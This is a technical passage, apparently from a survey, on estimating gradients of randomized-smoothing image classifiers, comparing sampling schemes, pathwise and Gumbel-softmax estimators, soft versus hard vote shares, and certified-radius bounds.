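Combining antithetic pairs with a constant baseline gains nothing, because the baseline cancels when we subtract one vote from the other. This agrees with the measurements in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing*, where antithetic pairs improved on ordinary random sampling only without the leave-one-out baseline. However, pairs do worst when the region for A is a half-space. If the region ends on both sides of the input, the two votes agree more often and pairs can have the lower variance.

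*Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) notes that even with antithetic pairs, the estimator tends to have high variance and scales poorly with the dimension d. Pairing wastes fewer noise vectors, but each vector still has noise in all d coordinates.

### Orthogonal directions and grids

Independent noise vectors partly overlap, so some sets of draws cover certain directions twice and others hardly at all. Making the vectors orthogonal prevents this. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) proves that orthogonal Gaussian directions keep the antithetic estimator unbiased and lower its mean squared error, even when each function value has independent noise.

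We can calculate the gain for hard votes at p = 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of one half turns every vote into plus or minus one half, so the estimate is a signed sum of noise vectors. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected cosine of such a sum when the q directions are orthogonal. For large d, it is about √(2q/(πd)).

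| Directions (d = 3,072) | Independent | Orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.161 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 3,072 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The gain is negligible while the number of samples is far below the dimension, which for ImageNet means almost always.

The best directions also depend on the errors in the function values. Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, assume unbiased errors that may be arbitrarily large. In their basic setting, the number of samples grows as d² for averages over random directions and as d³ for steps along the coordinate axes. They contrast this with a 2022 analysis by Berahas and colleagues, who assumed bounded errors and found orthogonal directions more accurate. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) covers both independent and orthonormal directions in one theory of estimating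 gradients from yes-or-no comparisons. The theory requires each direction's distribution to be unchanged by any rotation, which rules out randomly chosen coordinate axes.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the samples evenly over a grid. In *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing*, a randomised grid gave the lowest variance wherever it could be used, but k points on each of d axes require kᵈ samples. With 3,072 axes, even two points per axis would require 2³⁰⁷² samples, which is infeasible. The paper also tests Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly along each axis separately and works with any number of samples. When the task was to order five pictures of four-digit numbers, the best sampling strategy for Gaussian noise raised the share of fully correct orderings from 81.3% to 83.9% with about 1,000 samples, and from 84.2% to 84.4% with about 32,000.

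An image classifier is unlikely to gain even this much from adding Latin hypercube sampling to a baseline. The method removes the part of the error that depends on one coordinate at a time. On a half-space, that part is p·z_j, which the vote-share baseline already subtracts.

### Reusing noise and old votes

During training, Salman and colleagues use the same set of noise vectors for every step of an attack, which they suggest helps stabilise the attack. This makes sense with backpropagation through soft votes, because the attack then works on one fixed, smooth function.

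Reusing the same noise at every step does harm with hard votes. A small step changes few votes, so the next estimate has nearly the same error and the attack keeps moving in that wrong direction. With fresh noise, the errors of successive steps partly cancel. On a half-space, where the true direction never changes, 20 small steps with 128 fresh samples each are about as accurate as one step with 2,560. At p = 0.5 without a baseline, the combined movement has a cosine of 0.46 with the true direction, compared with 0.11 for a single step. An attack can therefore succeed even when each gradient estimate is poorly aligned with the true direction.

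A program can also keep the old votes and add them to the new ones. When Qiu and colleagues did this in the digit attack, the number of iterations fell further, from 1,240 to 856 and from 3,260 to 1,100. They show that the pooled votes estimate the average of the gradients at the current and earlier points, so the bias grows with the distance the search has moved. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) proves that, in reinforcement learning, evaluating new parameters on trajectories drawn under the old ones similarly reduces the noise but changes the function being optimised.

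For Gaussian noise, the likelihood-ratio weights from the previous section correct exactly for a move chosen in advance. In a search, however, the old votes determine the step, so the weights depend on the same noise as the errors in the first estimate, and the correction is no longer exact.

### Directions from another model

All these methods start without any information about the gradient's direction. *Structured Control Variates* found that, for reinforcement learning, a correction built from the structure of the problem outperformed antithetic, orthogonal and quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. For classifiers, the most useful extra information is the gradient of a surrogate, a similar network that the attacker can differentiate. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) biases its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient.

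Biased noise would alter a smoothed classifier's vote share, so we can instead keep the Gaussian noise and use the votes to measure the slope along the suggested direction u. The estimate is the average of (I − p)(u·z)/σ, and its standard error is about √(p(1−p)/N)/σ, which does not depend on d. For 1,000 votes at p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.016/σ. If u has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient of a half-space, the slope along u is 0.12/σ, more than seven times the standard error. A thousand votes are therefore plenty to check a suggested direction, but too few to find a good one from scratch.

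The benefit of a surrogate gradient depends heavily on how it is combined with random directions. For d = 3,072 and 200 random directions, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give an expected cosine with the true gradient of 0.20. Replacing one random direction with a surrogate gradient of cosine 0.3, and recording only the sign of the slope along it, raises this to just 0.21, because the surrogate gets the same weight as each of the 199 random directions. Measuring the actual slope along the surrogate gradient and along the combined random directions raises it to 0.36, but requires some extra queries.

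Ma and colleagues tested this on ordinary, unsmoothed ImageNet classifiers. They measured the average size of the smallest successful perturbation after 2,000 queries (smaller is better for the attacker). Against ResNet-101, a convolutional network, this average fell from 21.2 without a surrogate to 7.1 with one and 5.4 with five. Against the Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture, it fell from 53.4 without a surrogate to 39.4 with one and 12.1 with five. After 10,000 queries against the Swin Transformer, a single surrogate made almost no difference (9.6, compared with 9.9 without one), but five still reduced the average to 2.6.

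### The pathwise estimator on soft votes

Write F for the softmax probability of a class. The total variance of the pathwise estimator is

E‖∇F(x+ε) − ∇E[F(x+ε)]‖² / N

The number of samples needed depends on how much the network's gradient varies from one noisy copy to the next. The dimension does not appear in the formula, since backpropagation gives a zero gradient for coordinates that have no effect on the output.

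For the flat boundary, let the soft vote for A be Φ(t/s), where t is the distance from the boundary, positive on A's side, and s sets the width of the ramp between 0 and 1. Every sample gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, in the direction of increasing t, so a single draw gives the right direction and the variance affects only the length. The table gives each method's single-draw variance divided by the squared length of the gradient it estimates.

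| Method (d = 3,072) | Hard vote share 0.5 | Hard vote share 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score-function, hard votes, with baseline | 4,800 | 42,800 |
| Pathwise, ramp width σ | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Pathwise, ramp width σ/10 | 6 | 101 |
| Pathwise, ramp width σ/100 | 70 | 1,060 |

A steep ramp makes the pathwise estimator noisy as well. Most noisy copies land where the softmax is very close to 0 or 1 and its gradient is close to zero, while a few land on the ramp, where the gradient is very large. As s shrinks, the variance grows in proportion to 1/s, and in the limit the softmax becomes a step function, for which every sampled gradient is zero. In this example the ramp would have to be about 6,800 times narrower than the noise before the pathwise estimator became as noisy as the score-function estimator at p = 0.5. A higher softmax temperature widens the ramp, but it also moves the soft vote share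 away from the hard one.

In a real network the sample gradients also differ in direction, because the noise moves each copy to a place where the network responds to different features. We can measure this by backpropagating through pairs of independent noisy copies and comparing their gradients. If the gradients have similar lengths and an average cosine of ρ with each other, the average of N of them has a cosine of about

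1 / √(1 + (1−ρ)/(ρN))

with the true gradient of the soft vote share. Even when ρ is only 0.01, 128 samples give a cosine of 0.75. To do as badly as the score-function estimator at p = 0.5, the gradients would need an average cosine of about 0.0002.

Salman and colleagues found that with one noisy copy per step, their pathwise attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, so a single gradient was too noisy to be useful. The attack grew stronger as they added samples, with no noticeable improvement beyond 128. Their estimate was biased because they differentiated the logarithm of an average over a few samples. But the gradient of that logarithm is the average sample gradient divided by the average probability, so the logarithm changes only the length of each step's gradient, not its direction.

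Each pathwise sample typically takes about three times as much computation, because it needs a backward pass as well as a forward one, but this is small next to a difference in variance of several hundred times. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing* lists as a limitation of its own approach that estimators based on function values are generally competitive only where ordinary gradients do not exist. Hard votes are such a case, so the pathwise estimator's lower variance helps only to the extent that the gradient of the soft vote share points in the same direction as that of the hard vote share.

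## The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Gumbel-softmax, like the plain softmax, gives the pathwise estimator a smooth output, but it is more elaborate. It samples a class from the softmax probabilities and smooths that random choice. Researchers developed it for networks that make random choices partway through a computation and use the outcomes in later layers. After the vote, a smoothed classifier only takes an average, so most of this added complexity is unnecessary.

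### The Gumbel-max trick

Let θ₁, …, θ_K be the logits for K classes, and let Z be the sum of their exponentials. The softmax probability of class k is then π_k = exp(θ_k)/Z. To draw a class with exactly these probabilities, we can add an independent sample from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and take the argmax. Each sample is G = −ln(−ln U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. This method, called the Gumbel-max trick, works on raw logits, so the program never has to compute Z (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*).

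The proof takes a few lines. A Gumbel draw falls below g with probability exp(−e^(−g)), and its density at g is e^(−g)·exp(−e^(−g)). Suppose the noisy logit θ_k + G_k of class k has the value m. Class k wins if all the other noisy logits are below m, which has probability

∏_{i≠k} exp(−e^(θ_i−m))

Multiplying this by the density of θ_k + G_k at m gives e^(θ_k)·e^(−m)·exp(−Z·e^(−m)), because the exponents of all K classes add up to −Z·e^(−m). We then integrate over m, substituting v = e^(−m):

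P(class k wins) = e^(θ_k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−Zv) dv = e^(θ_k)/Z = π_k

### Smoothing the draw

The Gumbel-max trick moves all the randomness into G, whose distribution does not depend on the logits. The argmax is still there, however, and it still has no useful gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced it with a softmax at temperature τ:

y_k = exp((θ_k + G_k)/τ) / Σ_i exp((θ_i + G_i)/τ)

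Maddison and colleagues found the same distribution independently in the same year and named it the concrete distribution.

The table works through one draw for the logits from the first section, using the uniform numbers 0.40, 0.70 and 0.55.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
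| Noisy logit | 2.19 | 2.93 | 0.01 |
| Discrete draw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 | below 10⁻¹² |

Here "cat" scored slightly higher than "dog" before the noise was added, but "dog" had the highest score afterwards. At τ = 0.1 the output is almost one-hot, while at τ = 1 it is still a mixture.

### One pass through a smoothed classifier

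To estimate the gradient of a vote share with this method, a program takes the following steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise ε to the input x.
2. Run the network on x + ε to get the logits.
3. Add fresh Gumbel noise to each logit.
4. Divide by τ and apply the softmax, which gives a relaxed vote.
5. Repeat for N noisy copies and average the relaxed votes.
6. Backpropagate from the average for class c, through the softmax and the network, to x.

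Cullen and colleagues' search for larger certified radii has a "Full" version and an "Approximate" version. The "Full" version uses Gumbel-softmax in this way.

The Gaussian noise is part of the defence, since it defines the smoothed classifier. The Gumbel noise is used only in the gradient method, and it changes the quantity that the program differentiates. With Gumbel noise, the three logits above give a vote for "cat" only 53% of the time instead of every time. As τ falls towards zero, the average relaxed vote therefore approaches the soft vote share, not the hard one. At higher temperatures it differs from both. For example, with two classes and a softmax probability of 0.9 for the first, the relaxed votes for that class average 0.82 at τ = 1 and approach an even split as τ grows.

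### The straight-through variant

Some computations require a single class rather than a mixture, such as a program that must choose one branch of a parse tree. For these, the straight-through estimator outputs the discrete draw D in the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth substitute y in the backward pass. In code, the output is D + y − stop(y), where stop(y) equals y but is treated as a constant during backpropagation. The two y terms cancel in the forward pass, and only the first contributes a gradient in the backward pass.

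Two versions are common. In the plain straight-through estimator, y is the softmax of the logits without Gumbel noise. A 2013 paper by Bengio and colleagues popularised this version, and *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the perceptron, a neural network of the 1950s. In straight-through Gumbel-softmax, y is the tempered softmax of the same noisy logits that produced D.

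Ordinary Gumbel-softmax at least gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss computed from mixtures. The straight-through estimators use the original loss in the forward pass, but Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020) point out in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* that nobody has shown these estimators to be unbiased for the gradient of any function.

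### Why a low temperature makes the gradient noisy

For a single draw, the slope of y_k with respect to its own logit is y_k(1 − y_k)/τ. In the example above, the slope for "dog" is 0.23 at τ = 1 and about 0.006 at τ = 0.1. We want to estimate the slope of its softmax probability, which is 0.25. The draw is nearly useless for this at τ = 0.1, because "dog" won by a wide enough margin that a small change in its logit hardly affects the output.

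Other draws compensate for this, as they do on the steep softmax ramp in the previous section. If the two highest noisy logits are almost equal, the slope is close to 1/(4τ), which is 2.5 at τ = 0.1 and 25 at τ = 0.01. The probability of such a near-tie shrinks in proportion to τ, so the average slope stays about the same while the variance grows in proportion to 1/τ.

With two classes and equal logits, the averages have simple exact formulas. The true slope is 0.25.

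| Temperature | Average slope | Standard deviation of one draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.0 |

At τ = 1, the estimate has low variance but is a third below the true slope. At τ = 0.01, the bias is negligible, but the standard deviation of an estimate from a single draw is eight times the true slope.

In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show this trade-off in a random walk that steps up with probability p and down otherwise. The expected position after t steps has a slope of 2t with respect to p. At τ = 0.1, the average of their Gumbel-softmax estimates stayed close to the true slope, but single runs varied widely. At τ = 1, the estimates varied little between runs but drifted away from the true slope as t grew. At their setting of p = 0.4, the formula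 gives an average estimate of about 68 after 50 steps, when the true slope is 100. They found τ = 0.5 a good compromise.

The plain straight-through estimator works much better on the same random walk. The position is the sum of the individual steps, so the estimator returns 2 for each step and exactly 2t for every run, with no bias or variance. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues give the general rule that the plain estimator has low bias when the quantity of interest is close to linear in the random draw.

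### The 2016 experiments

Jang and colleagues tested their method on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. In the main experiment, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short random code and reconstructs the image from it. The code consisted of either 200 binary variables or 20 variables with ten possible values each. In a second experiment, they trained a network with random binary or ten-valued units to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half.

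Each gradient estimator used the best of six learning rates, chosen on a validation set. For the autoencoder, the temperature decreased during training but never went below 0.5. At test time, discrete samples replaced the relaxed ones, so Gumbel-softmax could not lower its test loss by passing mixtures to the decoder. The table gives the test losses, where lower is better.

| Estimator | Autoencoder, ten-valued code | Autoencoder, binary code | Half-digit prediction, ten-valued units |
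| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score-function | 110.6 | 112.2 | 73.1 |
| Plain straight-through | 110.9 | 116.0 | 61.8 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 107.8 | 111.5 | 59.7 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 101.5 | 105.0 | 59.0 |

The gap between 101.5 and 110.6 helped make Gumbel-softmax a standard tool, but it was measured on latent variables, which are hidden choices inside a network. These choices were passed to a nonlinear decoder network, and the experiment contained no classifier votes. The score-function estimator also used only a single loss value to estimate the gradient, while Gumbel-softmax could backpropagate through the decoder.

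### Successors

Later work tried to reduce the variance, the bias or both. Most of it used the same kind of test model, an autoencoder with a discrete code.

**Gumbel-Rao**, introduced by Paulus and colleagues, lowers the variance of the straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient without changing its expected value. Many different Gumbel draws produce the same winning class, and straight-through Gumbel-softmax uses only one of them in the backward pass. Gumbel-Rao keeps the winning class fixed and averages the backward gradient over K sets of Gumbel noise that would all have produced it. This requires no further evaluations of the loss.

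The benefit was largest at low temperatures. On a task where a network had to find parse trees for short arithmetic expressions, K = 10 raised accuracy from 38.8% to 66.4% at τ = 0.01, but only from 65.8% to 66.7% at τ = 1. For an autoencoder with 16-valued variables and small training batches, K = 1,000 reduced the straight-through version's loss from 98.8 to 96.8, no better than ordinary Gumbel-softmax. With batches ten times as large, the reduction was only 0.4.

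**ReinMax.** Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the plain straight-through estimator's bias. Write f(i) for the loss when the network chooses class i. The true gradient of the expected loss is

Σ_i Σ_j π_j · (f(i) − f(j)) · ∇π_i

so it depends only on differences in loss between choices. They proved that, at τ = 1, the expected straight-through gradient has this form, except that it replaces each difference with a straight-line extrapolation from the slope at j. ReinMax uses the average of the slopes at i and j, which gives the exact difference for any quadratic loss.

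One of Liu and colleagues' test problems shows the error. A program chooses X = 0 or X = 1, and the loss is (X − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 at X = 1 and 0.2025 at X = 0, so the best policy is always to choose 0. The slopes of the loss at these points are 1.1 and −0.9. If the program chooses 1 with probability q, the straight-through estimator follows the average slope 1.1q − 0.9(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.45, so training settles there and never reaches q = 0. ReinMax averages the two slopes with equal weight and gets 0.10, the true difference in loss. With 128 such choices, Liu and colleagues found that ReinMax came close to the optimum and that the plain straight-through estimator did poorly.

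Across six autoencoder settings, the average training loss was 103.2 for ReinMax, 105.2 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax, 107.1 for Gumbel-Rao and 116.7 for the plain estimator. On the parsing task, ReinMax scored 68.1% and straight-through Gumbel-softmax 67.3%, but the spread between runs was larger than the difference.

Tucker and colleagues proposed REBAR in 2017 to lower the variance of the score-function estimator while keeping it unbiased. REBAR subtracts a score-function term computed from a Gumbel-softmax sample, which serves as a baseline that changes with every draw, then adds back a low-variance estimate of that term's average. Liu and colleagues compared ReinMax with RELAX, a later relative of REBAR that learns its correction. On digit images with a binary code, the training loss was 97.8 for ReinMax, 102.0 for RELAX and 100.5 for the best unbiased method in the comparison.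 But the unbiased methods did better than ReinMax on simpler problems with few variables and large batches.

**ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV.** The second slope makes ReinMax noisier. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for its gradient in a small autoencoder, compared with 2.7 for the plain straight-through estimator. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisiest term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. ReinMax-CV keeps that term but subtracts a correlated Gumbel-softmax estimate and adds back its approximate average, as REBAR does. One of the two had the lowest test loss in five of six autoencoder settings, beating ReinMax by 0.3 to 0.7, and ReinMax had the lowest in the sixth. Wang and Bui note that methods with Gumbel-Rao averaging generally take about three times as long to run.

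### What happens when the loss is a vote

In a smoothed classifier, the quantity f is just the vote for class c, so f(i) is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise. It is one coordinate of the one-hot vector D, which makes it linear in D. Given the logits at one noisy input, the average over all Gumbel noise is then

E[D_c] = π_c

This is the plain softmax probability, which the program can compute directly and differentiate exactly. Averaging out the Gumbel noise analytically thus turns the discrete version of the method into the soft vote share that Salman and colleagues attacked without Gumbel noise.

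Jang and colleagues had good reason not to compute the exact average over their latent variables. Averaging over the ten values of one variable requires ten runs of the decoder, and 20 such variables have 10²⁰ combinations. A vote has no decoder after it, so its exact average requires only a softmax.

The plain straight-through estimator at τ = 1 gives the same gradient. The slope of a vote with respect to D is the same at every one-hot vector, so the straight-line extrapolation that Liu and colleagues identified as the source of bias is exact. The estimate doesn't depend on which class the program drew, so it has no variance given the logits, and its only variance comes from the Gaussian input noise.

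We can calculate the other methods' estimates in this case for two classes, with a softmax probability of 0.9 for the first. The true slope of the expected vote with respect to the first logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain softmax, or plain straight-through at τ = 1 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.105 | 0.080 |
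| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.38 |
| Gumbel-Rao, τ = 1, unlimited K | 0.105 | 0.028 |
| Gumbel-Rao, τ = 0.1, unlimited K | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| ReinMax | 0.090 | 0.12 |

The rows for Gumbel-softmax also apply to its straight-through version, because the two are identical when the slope of the loss is constant. Gumbel-Rao removes some of the noise but none of the bias. ReinMax is correct on average, but it returns 0.05 when the draw is the first class and 0.45 when it is the second. ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV were designed to reduce this noise, which the plain straight-through estimator does not have. REBAR would be unbiased, but it would use extra computation to estimate an average that is already known.

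The Gumbel noise can increase the number of noisy copies needed for a given sampling error. Suppose the gradients of the logits point in nearly unrelated directions from one noisy copy to the next, so that most of the sampling error comes from averaging too few copies. Suppose also that there are two classes and that the softmax probability is the same on every copy. Gumbel-softmax at τ = 0.1 then needs about 7 times as many copies as the plain softmax if that probability is 0.5, and about 18 times as many if it is 0.9. At τ = 1 the factors are only 1.2 and 1.6, but the bias is larger.

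Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, make a similar choice for image generators that output discrete tokens. They feed the softmax-weighted average of the token embeddings into the next network, with no Gumbel noise, so that the token choice adds no sampling variance to the gradient. Because the next network is nonlinear, this averaging changes the loss. Their bound on the change is proportional to how quickly the slope of the loss varies, and they argue that the change is small because their generators concentrate nearly all the probability on a few tokens. For a vote, the slope is constant, so the change is zero even when the softmax is spread over many classes.

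The certified radius and the logarithm that Salman and colleagues differentiated are both nonlinear in the vote shares, but they act on the average vote over all the noisy copies, so they only multiply the gradients of the vote shares by numbers. Errors in the estimated shares affect those numbers, and Gumbel noise adds to these errors. The argument would fail if a nonlinear step acted on each vote before the averaging, for example if another network took the predicted label as its input. The results from latent variables would then become relevant again.

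None of these methods recovers the gradient of the hard vote share. Gumbel-Rao, REBAR and ReinMax all estimate the gradient of the expected loss under random draws from the softmax, and for a vote that expectation is the soft vote share. A program can use argmax votes in the forward pass and softmax gradients in the backward pass, so that the vote shares it counts are those of the actual smoothed classifier. However, its gradient is still that of the soft vote share, apart from any multipliers computed from the counts.

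## Which vote share is being differentiated

The soft vote share can be far from the hard one even when the network predicts the same class on every noisy copy. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the logit of A exceeds that of B by 1 on every copy. The argmax is always A, so A's hard vote share is 1. The softmax probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 on every copy, so its soft vote share is also about 0.73. If a program adds Gumbel noise to the logits before taking the argmax, it selects A in about 73% of draws.

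Lowering the temperature τ moves Gumbel-softmax towards this soft vote share rather than the hard one. The program adds the noise before dividing by τ, so lowering τ doesn't change which class has the highest score.

The table gives the average vote for A and the radius that follows from it at σ = 0.5, ignoring sampling error.

| Kind of vote | Average, gap of 1 | Radius | Average, gap of 5 | Radius |
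| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 1 | unlimited | 1 | unlimited |
| Soft | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.993 | 1.24 |
| Gumbel, one-hot | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.993 | 1.24 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.661 | 0.21 | 0.973 | 0.96 |

With 100,000 samples, the confidence bound limits the hard radius to about 1.91. The soft radius depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the labels. Multiplying the weights and biases of the network's last layer by 5 would raise the soft radius from 0.31 to 1.24 without changing any prediction.

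Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) note in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* that earlier work treated the soft and hard averages as broadly interchangeable, although they measure different things.

### When the gradients point in different directions

If the logit gap depends only on the distance to a flat boundary, the soft and hard gradients point in the same direction, perpendicular to the boundary. Their directions differ when the network's confidence varies along the boundary.

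Suppose a network takes an input with two coordinates and classifies it as A whenever the first is positive. Where the second coordinate is positive, the softmax probability of A jumps almost directly from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Where it is negative, the probability rises gradually, along a Gaussian S-curve of width 3σ. The hard vote doesn't depend on the second coordinate, but the soft vote does, because moving into the gradual region lowers the average confidence in A.

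At a point 2σ from the boundary, where the second coordinate is zero, the hard vote share is 0.977 and the angle between the soft and hard gradients is 51 degrees. A small step along the soft gradient achieves 63% of the largest possible change in the hard vote share for a step of that length. The rest of the movement only lowers the network's confidence in the same labels. At a distance of σ, the angle is 26 degrees. More samples would not reduce either angle, because the difference between the gradients is bias, not variance.

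### Sharpening the softmax

A sharpened softmax does approach the hard vote as its inverse temperature β grows. It multiplies every logit by β before exponentiating:

F_β(class c) = exp(βθ_c) / Σ_i exp(βθ_i)

In an appendix, Salman and colleagues use this function to derive their attack on the soft vote share. They start from the hard vote, replace the argmax with F_β and set β = 1, which gives the ordinary softmax. The same scaling works for Gumbel votes if the program multiplies the logits by β before it adds the noise.

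The next table covers the two examples above at three values of β. Each slope is the derivative of the vote for A with respect to the logit gap.

| β | Average vote, gap of 1 | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Slope at a gap of 1 | Steepest slope | Angle to the hard gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 51° |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 1 | 10° |
| 16 | 0.9999999 | 2.59 | 0.000002 | 4 | 1° |

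As β grows, the bias disappears quickly, but the slopes become very uneven. At β = 16, a noisy copy with a gap of 1 contributes almost nothing, and a copy that lands on the boundary contributes 16 times as much as it would at β = 1. A larger β therefore makes the pathwise estimator noisier, just as a steeper ramp does.

As β grows, the average gradient converges to that of the hard vote share, but for any fixed set of noisy copies, a large enough β makes the estimated vote share nearly piecewise constant again. Salman and colleagues expected the best solution to improve with β while the problem became "increasingly ill-behaved", and they left open whether a gradient-based attack would benefit from a larger β.

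### Which classifier a certificate covers

The formula for R is valid for all of these votes because the 1/σ limit behind it requires only that each vote lie between 0 and 1. But each certificate covers only the classifier that produced the votes. Zhai and colleagues use the 1/σ limit to prove that R, when computed from soft vote shares, certifies the classifier that returns the class with the largest soft share.

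One-hot Gumbel votes come from a random base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers both deterministic and random base classifiers, so counting these votes gives a valid certificate for the randomized classifier. This classifier's average vote at each noisy input is the softmax probability, so after smoothing it returns the same class as the soft classifier. The certificate does not cover the original classifier, which votes by argmax.

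The hard and soft votes can even return different labels. Suppose the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49 on two thirds of the noisy copies, and assigns "dog" 0.99 on the rest. "Cat" wins the hard vote with a share of 0.67, but its soft share is 0.34, so "dog" wins the soft vote.

If the softmax probability of a class exceeds one half, the argmax must choose that class, so a soft share of q requires a hard share of at least 2q − 1. For the logit gap of 5, this gives a hard share of at least 0.987 and a radius of 1.11 for the original classifier, compared with 1.24 for the soft one. For the gap of 1, it gives no certificate, because 2 × 0.731 − 1 is below one half.

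*It's Simplex!* presents the formula for R as a method for hard votes and develops a separate certificate from differential privacy, a theory of how much one input can affect a random output. Cullen and colleagues report that, for some inputs, this certificate more than quintuples the radius obtained from softmax outputs. However, by Zhai and colleagues' theorem, R also applies to soft votes, and no certificate based only on the top two average votes can give a larger radius.

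### Confidence intervals for fractional votes

Hard votes and one-hot Gumbel votes are counts, so the standard Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for counts of yes-or-no outcomes, applies to them. Soft votes are fractions and need a different interval, as Delattre and colleagues point out. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each vote lies between 0 and 1. With n votes and a permitted error of α, it subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the average. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance S² and subtracts

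√(2S² ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

The table compares certified radii for 100,000 votes at 99.9% confidence, with σ = 0.5. In the last column, the Clopper–Pearson entry uses one-hot Gumbel votes that go to A 99.33% of the time, and the other entries use soft votes that all equal 0.9933.

| Interval | Every vote equals 1 | Gap of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.91 | 1.22 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.79 | 1.23 |
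| Hoeffding | 1.26 | 1.12 |

Zhai and colleagues certified nine CIFAR-10 networks with both hard and soft votes, and hard votes consistently gave the larger radius. A difference remained even as β went to infinity, where the two kinds of vote coincide. The middle column shows that this can happen because the Bernstein bound subtracts a positive amount even when the variance is zero. In the last column, soft votes do slightly better than Gumbel counts because drawing a class at random adds variance that the soft average lacks.

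Sparsemax returns the probability vector closest to the logits in Euclidean distance, which often sets small entries to exactly zero. The logits 2.1, 1.9 and −0.5 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and with two classes, a gap of 1 or more gives the larger logit the full vote. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* places sparsemax between hard votes, which give the widest margin between classes but can raise the variance, and softmax, which limits the variance but compresses the margin. The paper tunes a temperature to find the best balance. The drawback of sparsemax for gradient estimation is that its slope is exactly zero where one class has the full vote, so confidently classified copies contribute nothing.

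Compressed margins also cause a problem when there are many classes. The winner's soft share may fall below one half, and a certificate then needs a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample to the common shortcut of splitting the permitted error in two, and they show that dividing it by the number of classes is safe. On ImageNet, each bound would then get a thousandth of the permitted error. Their method uses a first batch of samples to group the unlikely classes together, which typically leaves three to five bounds. The objection seems to apply to *It's Simplex!* too, because that paper corrects for only two bounds.

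The order of averaging and applying Φ⁻¹ also matters. In *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, Liang (2025) treats hard votes as the discrete case and softmax or sparsemax votes as the continuous case. One of the continuous methods applies an approximation of Φ⁻¹ to each vote and then averages the results, but the theorem requires Φ⁻¹ of the average vote. If half the votes for A are 0.6 and half are 0.99, the correct radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.41, but averaging the exact Φ⁻¹ values gives 0.64. The gains Liang reports for this method are therefore not evidence of larger valid certificates.

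### Training on a soft radius

The score-function estimator works for the parameters of the noise distribution, its centre x and width σ. The network's weights do not appear in the noise density, so training the network for a larger certified radius requires a smooth substitute for the vote. MACER, the training method of Zhai and colleagues, uses the sharpened softmax as this substitute.

For each training image, MACER draws k noisy copies, averages their sharpened softmax outputs and computes the soft radius from the two largest averages. The first term of the loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low average probability. The second is the hinge loss on the radius, which applies only to images that the soft classifier gets right. After training, Zhai and colleagues discard the soft votes and certify the network with hard ones, so the mismatch between soft and hard votes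 can reduce performance but cannot invalidate a certificate.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, k = 16 and β = 16, MACER reached an average certified radius of 0.556 over test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Salman and colleagues' adversarial training reached 0.538, and Cohen and colleagues' training on noisy images reached 0.416. MACER took 62 hours, compared with 83 for adversarial training. At a radius of 0.75, however, adversarial training certified 47% of images and MACER 43%.

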